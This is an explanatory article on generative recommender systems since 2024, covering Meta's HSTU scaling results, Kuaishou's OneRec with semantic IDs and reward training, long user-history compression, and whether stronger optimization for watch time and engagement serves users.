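# Generative and preference-aligned recommender models since 2024

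## What a generative recommender is and what it replaced

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from a catalogue too large to browse: videos in a feed, songs in a stream, products in a shop. For about a decade, the large platforms built theirs as a chain of separate models, each narrowing the candidates for the next. Since 2024, several companies, including Meta, the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou and the Russian company Yandex, have begun replacing some or all of that chain with one large model. The new model processes a person's past actions in order, much as a language model processes text, and predicts what comes next. Some companies then train it further with methods borrowed from chatbot training, so that it favours items that a second model predicts the person will watch or like. In the companies' own experiments, engagement has mostly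 gone up. Whether the new systems also put more pressure on users is a separate question, and judging it requires some understanding of how both kinds of system work.

### One request through the cascade

Instagram's Explore page, where people look for new photos and videos, must choose from billions of items almost instantly, so Meta cannot run its best model on all of them. It uses a cascade, a pipeline in which separate models retrieve candidates, score them and re-rank them in stages. The early models use little compute per item, and the later ones use much more.

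Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, gives the number of items at each stage. Retrieval fetches up to 1,500 items, some from authors the user has engaged with and some that resemble items she has engaged with. Early-stage ranking keeps the best 100. Late-stage ranking orders those 100, and the top of the list appears on her screen.

The stages that need little compute use a method that Meta (2023) described in an engineering post about the same page. One neural network represents the user as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second does the same for each item. Engineers train the two networks so that a user's embedding lies close to those of items she is likely to engage with. Because neither network uses the other's input, Meta can compute the item embeddings in advance and retrieve items by searching for the embeddings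 closest to the user's. However, only the late-stage model can use facts about a user and an item together, such as how often this user has watched this author, and these are usually the most informative facts.

That last model takes each item separately and predicts what the user would do with it. Meta's predictions for Explore include the chance that the user will like, save or reshare the item, follow its author, watch more than 95% of a video, leave a reel within three seconds or click "Not Interested", as well as how long the user will probably watch. A formula then combines the predictions into one score. The version Meta published in 2023 is a weighted sum. It multiplies each predicted probability by a weight that engineers tune, adds the results for welcome behaviour such as clicks and likes, and subtracts the result for a request to see less of the same.

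Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when the user and the videos stay the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. At first, a click adds 1 point, a like adds 5 and a "see less" subtracts 20. A video with a 30% chance of a click, 2% of a like and 1% of a "see less" scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.20. A second video, with chances of 20%, 5% and 0.2%, scores 0.20 + 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.41 and ranks first. If a like instead adds 1 point and a "see less" subtracts 5, the first video scores 0.27 and the second 0.24, so the first ranks higher.

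Meta's engineers could apply rules after the formula to demote items that an integrity model flagged as potentially harmful, or to keep posts by the same author from appearing in a row.

Kuaishou ran the same kind of pipeline with a more elaborate formula, which its staff had revised for several years. *Pantheon* (Cao, Xu et al., 2025) describes replacing that formula in the company's live-streaming service with a small neural network that learns how to merge the predictions for each user. So a learned model was already replacing hand-set weights inside the cascade, although people at Kuaishou still had to decide which kinds of behaviour counted and where to start the search for their relative importance.

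### Why engineers found the design limiting

The simplest complaint about recommenders built in stages is that if retrieval drops a video the user would have loved, no later model can bring it back. *Алгоритмы собираются вместе*, an article on the Yandex system in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains this for a general audience. In *OneRec*, the first paper on Kuaishou's generative system, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that each stage sets an upper limit on how well the next can perform. Since engineers train the stages separately, improving one may not improve the final list.

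Conventional recommenders also have many parts. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes how Instagram uses machine learning to rank comments, notifications and tagging suggestions as well as feeds, and how a single surface has its own layers of sourcing, early ranking and late ranking. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes hundreds of conflicting goals from users, creators and the platform, which entered the pipeline at different stages.

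The same engineers reported that more than half of the resources Kuaishou used to serve recommendations went to moving and storing data. The ranking models, the most computationally demanding part of the pipeline, used only 4.6% of the arithmetic capacity of their graphics processors (GPUs) in training and 11.2% in serving, compared with about 40% for large language models. Utilization was low partly because Kuaishou handles more than 400,000 requests a second and allows less than half a second for each, which kept the models small.

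These numbers come from a team arguing for the replacement system it proposed, and they measure cost rather than the quality of the recommendations users saw. I would still take them seriously, because a company that puts its idle computing capacity to use can run a far larger model for each request, as Kuaishou later did.

The complaints leave out that people can intervene between the stages of a cascade. Meta said its last-stage rules gave it much better control over what users finally saw. A single model has fewer places to intervene, so its owners have to get the behavior they want through training or a filter at the end.

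### Two things called "generative"

A language model learns by next-token prediction. Engineers hide the next token (a word or piece of a word) and adjust the model to give the correct one a higher probability. A person's history on a platform is also a sequence, made up of actions such as watching, skipping or liking an item. A sequence model, usually a transformer like those behind chatbots, takes in these actions in order and predicts the next ones. This approach is appealing partly because it provides more training data. Likes are rare, as Yandex's *Sona Technical Report* (2026) notes, whereas next-token prediction gives the model something to learn from at every position in every history.

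People call such models generative recommenders, and they mean two different things by it.

In one sense, "generative" describes how the model is trained, and the model still scores candidate items. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Meta's HSTU system, represents a user's history as a series that alternates between items and the user's response to each. To rank a candidate, the system places it at the end of the series and predicts the action that would follow. This replaces the thousands of features that engineers designed by hand for older ranking models, but the output is still a set of predictions about a given item. The For You feed on the social network X works in a similar way. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, the code that X released in January 2026 contains a transformer, derived from the company's Grok language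 model, that takes in a user's history and outputs scores.

In the other sense, the model generates the identifier of the item it recommends, one token at a time, and does not need a list of candidates to start from. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, introduced this approach to recommendation at Google under the name TIGER, and Kuaishou's OneRec follows it. In both senses, the model recommends existing videos or songs rather than creating new ones.

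A less common kind of generative recommender writes the title of the next item in ordinary words. *Understanding Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs from a Model-scaling View* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with generating coded identifiers, using Amazon product reviews. Models that used coded identifiers soon stopped improving as they grew, while those that wrote titles kept improving. The large deployed systems that generate their output nonetheless use codes.

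### How a video gets its code

A semantic ID is a short code of a few tokens that stands for an item, built so that similar items share their first tokens. It spares the model from choosing directly among all items, which would be impractical at Kuaishou, where there are billions of videos and the set changes all day. Semantic IDs are usually built by residual quantization, which means making a rough approximation and then approximating the remaining error.

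In an invented example, a clip shows a woman repairing a bicycle chain on her kitchen table. A pretrained model first turns the clip into an embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this one has only two, (7.30, 4.60).

1. At the first level there is a codebook, a numbered list of 8,192 reference points. An algorithm has placed each point at the centre of a cluster of videos. The nearest one to the clip is number 1207, at (8.00, 4.00), so the first token is 1207. Subtracting that point from the clip leaves an error, the residual, of (−0.70, 0.60).
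2. The second codebook has 8,192 points of its own, fitted to the residuals from the first level. The nearest is number 88, at (−0.50, 0.50). The second token is 88, and the residual shrinks to (−0.20, 0.10).
3. In the third codebook the nearest point is number 5310, at (−0.15, 0.10). That is the last token, and the error of (−0.05, 0.00) that remains is simply lost.

The clip's semantic ID is (1207, 88, 5310). Adding the three points gives (7.35, 4.60), close to the clip's original position. A video about bicycle brakes, at (7.40, 4.30), would also be nearest to point 1207 and could well share 88, but differ in the third token. A pasta recipe would have a different first token. Nobody names the clusters, so a token's meaning is whatever its videos have in common.

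The embedding determines which items count as similar. TIGER derived it from text such as a product's title, price, brand and category. OneRec derives it from a video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five of its frames, then adjusts it so that videos with the same audience lie near each other. Two videos can therefore have neighbouring codes partly because they appeal to the same people.

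Three levels of 8,192 codes give 8,192³ combinations, about 550 billion. If Kuaishou held five billion videos and each had its own code, fewer than one code in a hundred would name anything. Yet at each step the model chooses among only 8,192 tokens. It gives the bicycle clip a probability by multiplication:

P(clip | history) = P(1207 | history) × P(88 | history, 1207) × P(5310 | history, 1207, 88)

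If the three factors are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, the clip's probability is their product, 0.001. To recommend, the system usually runs a beam search. It keeps the most probable first tokens, extends each with its most probable second tokens, discards the less probable pairs and repeats the step for the third token. This produces a few hundred complete codes without scoring the whole catalogue.

*When Do Pretrained Audio Representations Help Music Recommendation?* (2026) describes the design trade-off. More codes per level add branches at each step, while more levels make the approximation finer but the code longer. Yandex chose three levels of 32,000 codes for its music catalogue.

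The method causes three problems, and engineers have found ways around the first two. First, a model can produce a code that belongs to no item. Rajput and colleagues found this rare in their tests, and a system can prevent it by limiting each step to continuations that exist. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) offers a fast procedure for doing so. Second, several items can end up with the same code. TIGER adds another token to tell them apart, so two products under (7, 1, 4) become (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 1, 4, 1), while Yandex passes all the tracks under one code to a scoring module. Third, quantization discards the remainder. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites evidence that this substantially changes which items are closest to one another, so a model that works with codes alone may miss small differences that matter to a particular user.

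In return, the approach works better for new items. A newly uploaded video has no viewers, but it has a code whose first tokens link it to what the model has learned about similar videos. TIGER showed this on a small scale, with a model of about 13 million parameters and three categories of Amazon products. The tests used past data and involved no live users.

### How much of the cascade goes

Deployed systems have gradually removed the older pipeline. The evidence comes mostly from A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a different system and compare their behaviour with everyone else's.

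Spotify took the small step of adding a generative model, GLIDE, as one more source of podcast candidates, which its existing ranker then scored with all the others. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports that over 21 days, about 34% of the recommendations in the test group came from GLIDE, and listeners found more shows that were new to them, with no loss in overall engagement.

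*Gryphon* (2026) went further on a music service, replacing more than 15 candidate generators and a preliminary ranker with one generative model. The old generators together produced 10,000 tracks per request, which the preliminary ranker cut to 3,000. The new model passed 1,000 tracks to the final ranker, which was unchanged. Total listening time rose by 0.25%, too little to distinguish from chance, so the benefit was a simpler system. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) also replaced the final ranker, and listening time rose by 1.62%.

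Yandex built its Sona model on the Gryphon design and tested it on smart speakers, where music starts without the listener choosing an artist or a mood. One model again replaced the whole cascade. The company measured 4.53% more active users, 6.30% more listening time and 11.42% more likes. The test lasted seven days, according to Kommersant, so it could show whether people listened more at first but not what they would think of the model after a year.

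Sona also blurs the distinction between the two senses of "generative", because the same model generates semantic IDs and then scores the tracks they stand for. It is therefore safer to check what a system generates and what still does the scoring than to rely on its label.

### From prediction to reward

The *OneRec Technical Report* from Kuaishou describes a limit of next-token prediction. User histories record responses to items selected by the old recommender, so a model trained only to continue those histories largely learns to imitate that recommender. To get past this limit, Kuaishou's engineers borrowed the second phase of training from language models, along with some of its vocabulary.

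The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over what to show a given user. For the woman who watches repair videos, it might give the bicycle clip a probability of one in a thousand and the pasta recipe almost zero, and training changes these probabilities.

A reward model, which is a separate model that predicts how a user will respond to an item or a list, determines the direction of the shift. Engineers train the policy to raise the reward model's score. The reward model can score items that the user has never seen, which logs of past behaviour cannot provide, but its scores are only estimates.

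Many training methods limit how far the policy can move from a reference policy, which is an earlier version of the model. The reward model is reliable only on data similar to its training data, so without this limit the policy may recommend items that score well because the reward model is wrong about them.

An A/B test then shows whether the predicted improvement occurs with real users. Kuaishou ran its main test of OneRec on 5% of traffic for a week and looked first at App Stay Time, the total time a user spends in the app. At that scale, the company counts a change of 0.1% as statistically significant.

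### Four questions about pressure

Every recommender selects what a user sees, and selecting for a measured target is not new, but how strongly a system does so can change. This strength is the system's optimization pressure, and it breaks down into four questions.

1. How many options does the system search? The size of the catalogue is a poor guide. In the Explore request above, billions of items stood at the entrance and the best-informed model chose among 100. The number that matters is how many items had a real chance of reaching the screen.

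2. How well does the system predict the target for this particular user? This interacts with the first question, and a simple model shows how. Suppose that the true value of the target, say minutes watched, varies across n independent options in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that predictions correlate with it at ρ. If the two together are also normally distributed, picking the option with the highest prediction gains, on average, ρ × σ × m(n) over picking at random, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. That maximum is about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.9 for 10,000. A search a hundred times as wide therefore adds only about half to the gain, whereas doubling ρ doubles it. Real catalogues are less tidy, but the lesson probably carries over: knowing the user better can matter more than searching further.

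3. How far does the target depart from what the user would endorse on reflection? Watch time and likes are proxies, measurable quantities that a company optimizes in place of what is really wanted. A minute that someone would gladly spend again and a minute that she regrets the next morning add the same amount to watch time. Where the proxy and her considered judgement agree, a wide search and accurate prediction serve her well. Where they part, the same strengths work against her.

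4. How far ahead does the target look? It may cover the next click, the session, the week or longer. Yandex's engineers describe the choice as the central tension in music: familiar tracks reliably keep people listening now, while the discovery of new favourites pays off later. A target with a longer view can make room for discovery. It can also give credit for forming a habit, and a rise in next month's listening time looks the same either way.

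## Meta's HSTU and the scaling laws of recommenders

Language models predict text better as developers train them with more computation, and the improvement follows regular curves called scaling laws. Older ranking models had no comparable curve, and their quality levelled off after a point as engineers made them larger. In 2024, Meta's engineers claimed to have found a scaling law for recommenders with HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units). The claim matters for optimization pressure because a company that can get better predictions of each user by paying for more computation will probably do so.

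### From a thousand features to one history

Meta's previous ranking model took in about a thousand numerical features and fifty categorical ones. A numerical feature might be the share of cycling posts a user has clicked on, and a categorical one might be the user's language or the creators she follows. Hundreds of people had worked on such models over several years.

Zhai and colleagues replace these features with a single time series. They start with the longest record they have of a user, usually the items she engaged with, in order. Facts that change slowly, such as her language or city, enter the series only when they change. If she uses the app in Spanish for 300 days and then switches to English, the series gains two entries rather than hundreds. The series omits the counters and ratios because they summarize events it already contains. A model with enough capacity and a long enough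 history should be able to infer ratios such as her click rate on cycling posts from those events.

Because a user's responses alternate with the items, the model can learn to predict the response to every item from everything before it. One pass over a history of 1,000 items therefore yields 1,000 training examples. The conventional method treats each item as a separate example and processes the history again for each one. Training on whole histories reduces the computation by a factor that grows with their length.

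The arrangement also helps accuracy, because a candidate item sits in the same sequence as the history and the model can compare the two from its first layer onward. To reduce computation when serving users, Meta's engineers attach many candidates to one history, block the candidates from influencing one another, and process the history once for the whole batch. The new ranker needed 285 times as much arithmetic as the old one, but on the same hardware budget it scored candidates 1.5 times as fast when there were 1,024 of them and 2.48 times as fast when there were 16,384.

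### Attention without softmax

A transformer's attention mechanism scores each earlier event by comparing it with the current item. The softmax function then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the model takes a weighted average of the events. This average doesn't preserve the number of relevant events. Suppose one user has watched 2 bicycle-repair videos and another has watched 50, the videos are all alike, and nothing else in either history is relevant. Softmax gives each video a weight of 1/2 for the first user and 1/50 for the second, so the two averages are the same. The model therefore loses the difference between 2 and 50, which is essential for predicting how long each user will watch the next repair video.

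HSTU adds the events up without forcing the weights to sum to 1:

output for item i = Σⱼ SiLU(qᵢ · kⱼ + bᵢⱼ) × vⱼ

The product qᵢ · kⱼ measures how relevant the earlier event j is to item i, bᵢⱼ adjusts for the event's position and age, and vⱼ holds the event's content. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive scores almost unchanged and brings very negative ones close to zero. In the example, the second user's sum is 25 times as large as the first user's. A normalization step, included to keep training stable, then removes the overall size of the result. The intensity of a preference therefore survives only as the size of one part of the result relative to the others.

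The experiments partly support removing softmax. Zhai and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which users keep returning to a few favourite categories while new items constantly appear. The model's top ten guesses included the right item in 6.2% of cases with softmax and 8.9% without it. On Meta's own data, a standard transformer was too unstable to train for ranking, but an improved transformer of the kind that language models use came close to HSTU. Its error was higher than HSTU's by 0.0008 on the main engagement task and 0.0017 on the main consumption task, and Meta considers a difference of 0.001 significant. Much of HSTU's advantage was in efficiency, since it ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the transformers and used half the memory.

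### Where the 1.5 trillion parameters sit

HSTU's published size of 1.5 trillion parameters is comparable to that of very large language models, but most of those parameters are probably in embedding tables, which store a list of numbers for each item or other identifier. Zhai and colleagues give no breakdown, but the largest configuration they tested had 24 layers and a width of 1,024. If the vectors inside each layer are equally wide, a layer has roughly 5 million parameters and the whole stack about 125 million. A table with 1,024 numbers for each of 1.5 billion identifiers would hold about 1.5 trillion. Meta's engineers also discuss the memory needed for a vocabulary of 10 billion identifiers, so a table of that size is plausible.

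On this estimate, the part of HSTU that processes a user's history is small compared with language models. Training still takes a lot of computation because the network learns from an enormous number of user actions. Over a year, training the biggest version used close to the amount of computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### What happened with live users

In A/B tests, HSTU as a ranker raised Meta's main engagement event by 12.4%, the only one of these results reported in the abstract, and its main consumption event by 4.4%. As an additional source of candidates, it raised them by 6.2% and 5.0%. When it replaced the existing main source, it raised them by 5.1% and 1.9%.

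Zhai and colleagues do not identify the two events. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, a later Meta paper by Ding, Course and colleagues (2026), gives sharing as an example of an engagement task and finishing a video as an example of a consumption task. If the 2024 events were similar, the new ranker had a much larger effect on how often people reacted than on how much they watched.

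The offline results are in normalized entropy, the standard measure of prediction error in this part of the industry. It starts from log loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. Dividing the model's log loss by that of a constant guess gives

normalized entropy = log loss of the model ÷ log loss of always predicting the average rate

Normalized entropy is 0 for a perfect model and 1 for a model that always predicts the average rate, such as 5% when 5% of viewers share a video. HSTU lowered normalized entropy from 0.4982 to 0.4845 for engagement and from 0.7842 to 0.7645 for consumption.

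Two of the comparisons show where the improvement came from. Zhai and colleagues trained a version in the older style, which considers only the items a user interacted with. Its engagement predictions were nearly as good, but its error on consumption rose to 0.7903, worse than the old ranker's. In retrieval, what people did with earlier items was far more informative than what the items were about. A version that had only the items' content put the right item in its top 100 in 11.6% of cases, against 36.9% for the full model.

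### What ten times the compute buys

Zhai and colleagues trained models of many sizes and fitted curves to the results. With C as training compute in petaFLOPs (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations) per day, the two most useful are:

- hit rate at 100 = 0.15 + 0.0195 ln C
- normalized entropy = 0.549 − 0.0053 ln C

The hit rate is the share of cases in which the right item is among the model's top 100. Because ln 10 is about 2.30, ten times the compute raises the hit rate by 0.0195 × 2.30, or 4.5 percentage points. It also lowers normalized entropy by 0.0053 × 2.30, or about 0.012. Meta's rule of thumb is that a reduction of 0.001 in normalized entropy generally improves its top-line metrics by about 0.5%. If that held linearly, ten times the compute would improve those metrics by about 6%.

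HSTU's A/B test shows that the rule is only approximate. By the rule, the fall of 0.0137 in engagement error should have brought a 6.9% gain, but the actual gain was 12.4%. The fall of 0.0197 in consumption error should have brought a 9.9% gain, but the actual gain was 4.4%. Both predictions were off by a factor of about two, in opposite directions, so the 6% is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

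In their abstract, Zhai and colleagues write that quality scales as a "power-law of training compute", but the formulas printed on their charts are logarithmic. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. Under a logarithmic law, it subtracts the same amount. Calculating both across the range of Meta's chart for ranking shows how little the difference matters there:

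| Training compute (petaFLOPs per day) | Error, logarithmic fit | Error, power law with the same endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5124 | 0.5124 |
| 10,000 | 0.5002 | 0.4999 |
| 100,000 | 0.4880 | 0.4877 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4758 | 0.4758 |

The two curves never differ by more than about 0.0003, well below what Meta counts as significant. Three orders of magnitude are too few to tell them apart, and the choice would matter only when extrapolating much further. A logarithmic hit rate would eventually exceed 100%, so at least that curve must stop holding at some point.

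On either reading, each further reduction of 0.012 requires ten times the current compute. A reduction of 0.001 requires only about 21% more, and a company with billions of users may well pay for that to gain half a percent.

The older models were sometimes better at the low end of the compute range, where hand-designed features still gave them an advantage, but they stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. HSTU's advantage therefore depends on using a lot of compute and on lengthening user histories as the network grows. Scaling the two together matters more for recommenders than for language models.

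### The claim in other hands

Kuaishou trained its OneRec model at four sizes, from 15 million to 2.633 billion parameters, and the larger models had lower next-token loss. The two largest activate only some of their parameters for each token, so the models differ less in computation than in parameter count. Most of the improvement from additional training data came within the first 10 billion samples. Improvement then slowed sharply but continued past 100 billion.

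Kuaishou's engineers also varied how many candidates OneRec generated for each request. In live tests of a version without reward training, generating 32, 128 and 512 candidates raised watch time by 1.62%, 4.61% and 6.32% over the old cascade. The first fourfold increase added 3.0 percentage points and the second 1.7. The number of videos people viewed fell by 4.18%, 12.75% and 15.54%, so generating more candidates led people to watch fewer videos for longer. The recommendations may have been better, or they may only have held people's attention longer. The engineers cautioned that such gains in duration need not indicate good recommendations.

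Most scaling results concern prediction error on past data. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu et al., 2026) instead reports A/B tests of four sizes of GR4AD, an advertising model that Kuaishou trains towards advertising revenue. As the model grew from 0.03 to 0.32 billion parameters, the revenue gain over the older system rose from 2.13% to 4.43%. With the size fixed at 0.16 billion, widening the beam search from 128 to 1,024 raised the gain from 2.33% to 4.21%. On average over those ranges, doubling the model size added about 0.67 percentage points and doubling the search width about 0.63. Four sizes are too few to establish a scaling law, but the tests show that scale can affect revenue on a live platform. They also show that a company can optimize harder for revenue after training by making the same model search more widely.

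The most serious evidence against scaling is the early plateau that Liu and colleagues found in models that generate semantic IDs. They varied the recommender from 0.3 million to 3.1 billion parameters, and accuracy stopped improving at about 13 million. Using a larger language model to embed product descriptions did not help, even at 11 billion parameters instead of 77 million, and neither did longer semantic IDs or larger codebooks. They attribute the plateau to the semantic IDs, which lose the detail that a better language model captures. The models that wrote titles ultimately performed up to 20% better.

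OneRec most likely kept improving at 200 times that size because it had more data. Liu and colleagues used three categories of Amazon reviews and limit their finding about the recommender's size to a fixed amount of training data, while Kuaishou had billions of samples. Kuaishou also got better results by enlarging its codebooks from 8,192 to 32,768 entries, whereas going beyond 256 generally made results worse in the Amazon experiments. The loss of detail in semantic IDs may still limit the large systems eventually, but the Amazon results cannot show at what point.

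### Making the curve cheaper

By 2026, much of the work had moved from showing that recommenders scale to reducing the compute that scaling requires. The main demand for compute comes from self-attention, which compares each event in a user's history with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the history roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

Ding and colleagues redesigned HSTU around this problem. They merge each response with its item instead of giving it a separate position in the sequence, which reverses the interleaving introduced in 2024 and halves the length. They mask the responses for candidates because those are what the model has to predict. Each event attends only to its neighbours and to one fixed window of the history, and the deeper layers process only the most recent part. With histories of 16,384 events, the original design lowered error by 0.44% from a small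 baseline and needed 4.69 trillion operations per example when serving. The new design lowered error by 0.78% and needed 0.44 trillion operations.

The paper mainly claims a scaling slope 21.4 times as steep in serving and 5.3 times as steep in training. These slopes come from straight lines fitted to error against compute, rather than against the logarithm of compute, so they are not comparable with the 2024 formulas. A straight line also fits the original HSTU poorly. In the published results, its first 2.6 trillion extra operations improved accuracy by 0.34%, and the next 1.9 trillion by only 0.10%. It is safer to conclude that Meta can now reach a given accuracy with a small fraction of the compute it needed before.

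*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Meta's advertising engineers, describes another way to save computation. When a user does something that the system counts as high-value, a large model runs outside the request and stores a compressed summary of the user. A small model then uses the summary to rank advertisements immediately. The large model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the user's history as the small one, and about half of any improvement in it carries over to the final ranking. Conversions, which are actions advertisers want, such as purchases, rose by 4.3% on Facebook's Feed and Reels.

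Like the HSTU paper, *LLaTTE* describes a power law but fits a logarithmic curve. Its more important finding is that the slope can change. Additional computation improved results more when the events in a history carried embeddings of their content as well as identifiers, although content alone had performed poorly in Meta's 2024 tests. Adding layers did little until the model was about 256 dimensions wide.

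LinkedIn's results make a single scaling law for recommenders look doubtful. In *TransX Technical Report*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) enlarged the parts of their model separately. Making the history encoder deeper helped at first and then stopped helping. With more training data, it became better to enlarge the part that compares a candidate with the history. The stored summary of each user hardly needed to grow. In live tests, the system raised click-through by 6.02% and conversions by 4.45% over a model similar to HSTU. That baseline processed at most 512 tokens of history, while the new system was designed for much longer histories, so the gains probably reflect extra information about users as well as a better design.

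### Prediction and benefit

These results are good evidence that larger sequence models predict logged behaviour better, and the live tests suggest that the improvement reaches users. Pressure therefore rises with scale in at least one respect, which is how accurately a system predicts its target for a particular person. The logarithmic curve alone would slow that rise, but more efficient designs have offset some of the extra compute required.

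The curves measure prediction error, hit rates and revenue, so none of them can show whether users benefit. Ding and colleagues list the gains from their 30-day A/B tests under the heading "user value". A consumption metric rose 4.11%, three engagement metrics rose between 2.27% and 8.2%, and two top-line metrics, a group that includes visits and daily active users, rose 0.217% and 0.037%. Meta regards even the top-line gains as highly significant, but consumption grew about twenty times as much as the larger of them. The same numbers would result whether people found more that they liked or the feed became better at keeping those who had already opened the app.

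Larger recommenders could benefit users, because better prediction can serve any target, including whether a user later says her time was well spent. Zhai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models of whole histories could trace long-term outcomes back to individual recommendations and so reduce clickbait and false news. A company could test for such benefits by surveying users at each model size and plotting their answers against compute, alongside watch time. None of these teams reports such survey data, but if satisfaction and watch time rose together, that would strongly suggest that scaling helps users.

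## Kuaishou's 100,000-video user histories and the targeting of individuals

Before 2024, Kuaishou's ranking models used a user's latest 10,000 views, which covered three to four months. OneRec accepts up to 100,000, or roughly three years at the same rate. A longer record should help a system predict how a user will respond, but it may also contain a good deal of information about her health, money or habits that she never meant to share.

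### The cost of a long history

Self-attention, whose cost grows with the square of a history's length, becomes prohibitive at 100,000 events. Chai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LONGER*, a paper from TikTok's owner ByteDance, give a formula for the arithmetic in one standard transformer layer:

operations = 24 × L × d² + 4 × L² × d

Here L is the number of events and d is the width of the vectors that represent them. The first term covers the work on each event separately, and the second covers the comparisons. With 2,048 events and a width of 32, a layer needs about 587 million operations, of which 537 million are for comparisons. With 100,000 events, a history 49 times as long, it needs about 1.28 trillion operations, nearly 2,200 times as many.

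The usual way around this was to search the history first. For each candidate video, a fast model picked the 100 most relevant past videos, and a more thorough model processed only those. Kuaishou's version, TWIN, searched a user's latest 10,000 views. To go further back, the company had to shorten the history before searching it.

### From 100,000 videos to 128 vectors

People watch many similar videos, and *TWIN V2* (Si, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses this repetition to compress their viewing histories. A basketball fan may have watched hundreds of basketball clips, and a few entries can represent most of them.

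The method first sorts a user's videos into five groups by the share of each video watched, so that finished clips are not grouped with skipped ones. It then splits each group into clusters of similar videos and keeps splitting until every cluster has fewer than 20. The number of clusters at each split is the group's size raised to the power 0.3, rounded down. If a user finished 20,000 videos, the first split makes 19 clusters of about 1,050. If the clusters stay equal in size, further splits leave about 130, then 33, then 16 videos in each. In practice the average cluster holds about 10 videos, so the history shrinks to about a tenth of its length. Kuaishou repeats the clustering every two weeks, separately from serving recommendation requests.

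One artificial entry then represents each cluster. Its numerical features, such as viewing time, are averages over the cluster. Features that can't be averaged, such as the author's identity, come from the video nearest the cluster's centre. For each candidate, the system finds the 100 most relevant clusters and adds the logarithm of each cluster's size to its relevance score. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this correction gives a cluster of 16 videos 16 times the weight of an equally relevant single video, and accuracy fell without it.

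OneRec has no candidate videos to search the user's history with, so its summary of the user must be useful whatever it generates. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, the system clusters videos by the content embeddings that also underlie their semantic IDs, and represents the long history with 2,000 positions. For a user with the full 100,000 videos, each position stands for about 50. A small network then reduces the 2,000 positions to 128 vectors. Each vector starts as a learned query that takes a weighted average of all the positions, and two layers of this produce the final summary.

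OneRec processes recent behaviour separately. It receives the user's last 20 videos and up to 256 that the user engaged with strongly, each with its author, time, viewing time and any like, comment or dislike. One more vector describes the user, including age and gender. With the 128 vectors from the compressed history, the input has 1 + 20 + 256 + 128 = 405 positions. Comparing them all with one another takes about 164,000 comparisons, against 10 billion for the raw history.

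Kuaishou's engineers may eventually compress user histories less. In their largest model, describing past videos by semantic IDs worked as well as giving each video its own embedding. Using semantic IDs removes the need for enormous embedding tables, and the engineers expect the savings to let the model process tens of thousands of interactions.

### How other companies handle long histories

Chai and colleagues designed LONGER to avoid a separate search, which can discard events useful to the main model. LONGER merges neighbouring events into one position, and merging them in groups of four reduces the computation in a typical layer by 43%. In the first layer, only the most recent positions and a few summary positions draw information from the whole sequence. Later layers process only those positions.

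A second ByteDance system, described in *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025), trains on histories averaging about 2,000 events but uses up to 10,000 when serving recommendations. This gives it the benefit of longer histories without the compute needed to train on them. Pinterest's ranker, described in *TransAct V2* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025), still searches each user's history for the past actions closest to each candidate and passes several hundred of them to a small transformer. It also always includes the latest actions, whether or not they resemble the candidate.

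| System | Longest history | What the main model processes |
|---|---|---|
| TWIN V2 (Kuaishou) | 100,000 videos | 100 clusters chosen for each candidate |
| OneRec (Kuaishou) | 100,000 videos | 128 summary vectors, plus recent and strongly liked videos |
| LONGER (ByteDance) | 10,000 events | Merged events, with recent ones drawing on the rest |
| TransAct V2 (Pinterest) | About 10,000 actions | Several hundred actions chosen for each candidate |

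The history lengths are not directly comparable because Pinterest counts only deliberate actions, such as saving, clicking or hiding an image. 10,000 of these actions may span years, while a heavy Kuaishou user can watch that many videos in a few months. Meta's 2026 design processes about 16,000 events with 18 layers of self-attention. Ding and colleagues argue that designs that let only the candidates or recent events query the history give up accuracy to save computation.

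### What the added history buys, and for whom

ByteDance's offline tests give the clearest comparison because they include the same older model with short and long histories. The tests measured how well each model predicted which advertisements would lead to a conversion, using AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ad that led to a conversion above a randomly chosen one that didn't. The base model scored 0.8397. An attention model scored 0.8470 with only the latest 50 actions and 0.8498 with the long history. The latest 50 actions accounted for about 72% of the improvement. The older actions added the remaining 0.0028, more than three times the gain ByteDance considers significant.

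LONGER itself reached 0.8529. In A/B tests on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, it raised orders per user by 7.9% in live-stream shopping and 4.6% in short-video shopping. Two measures of value to advertisers rose by 1.1% to 2.2%. These tests compare whole systems, so part of the gain may come from the new design.

At Kuaishou, TWIN V2 raised watch time by 0.67% to 0.80% over TWIN in three parts of the app. Besides using longer histories, it made each of the 100 entries stand for several videos. Si and colleagues think this explains why even users with short histories got better predictions. At Pinterest, an offline score for predicting saves rose by 13.31% with the lifelong history and by 8.92% without it. Kuaishou has published no such comparison for OneRec. Its only test of richer inputs added the long history, the recent videos and many other features at once.

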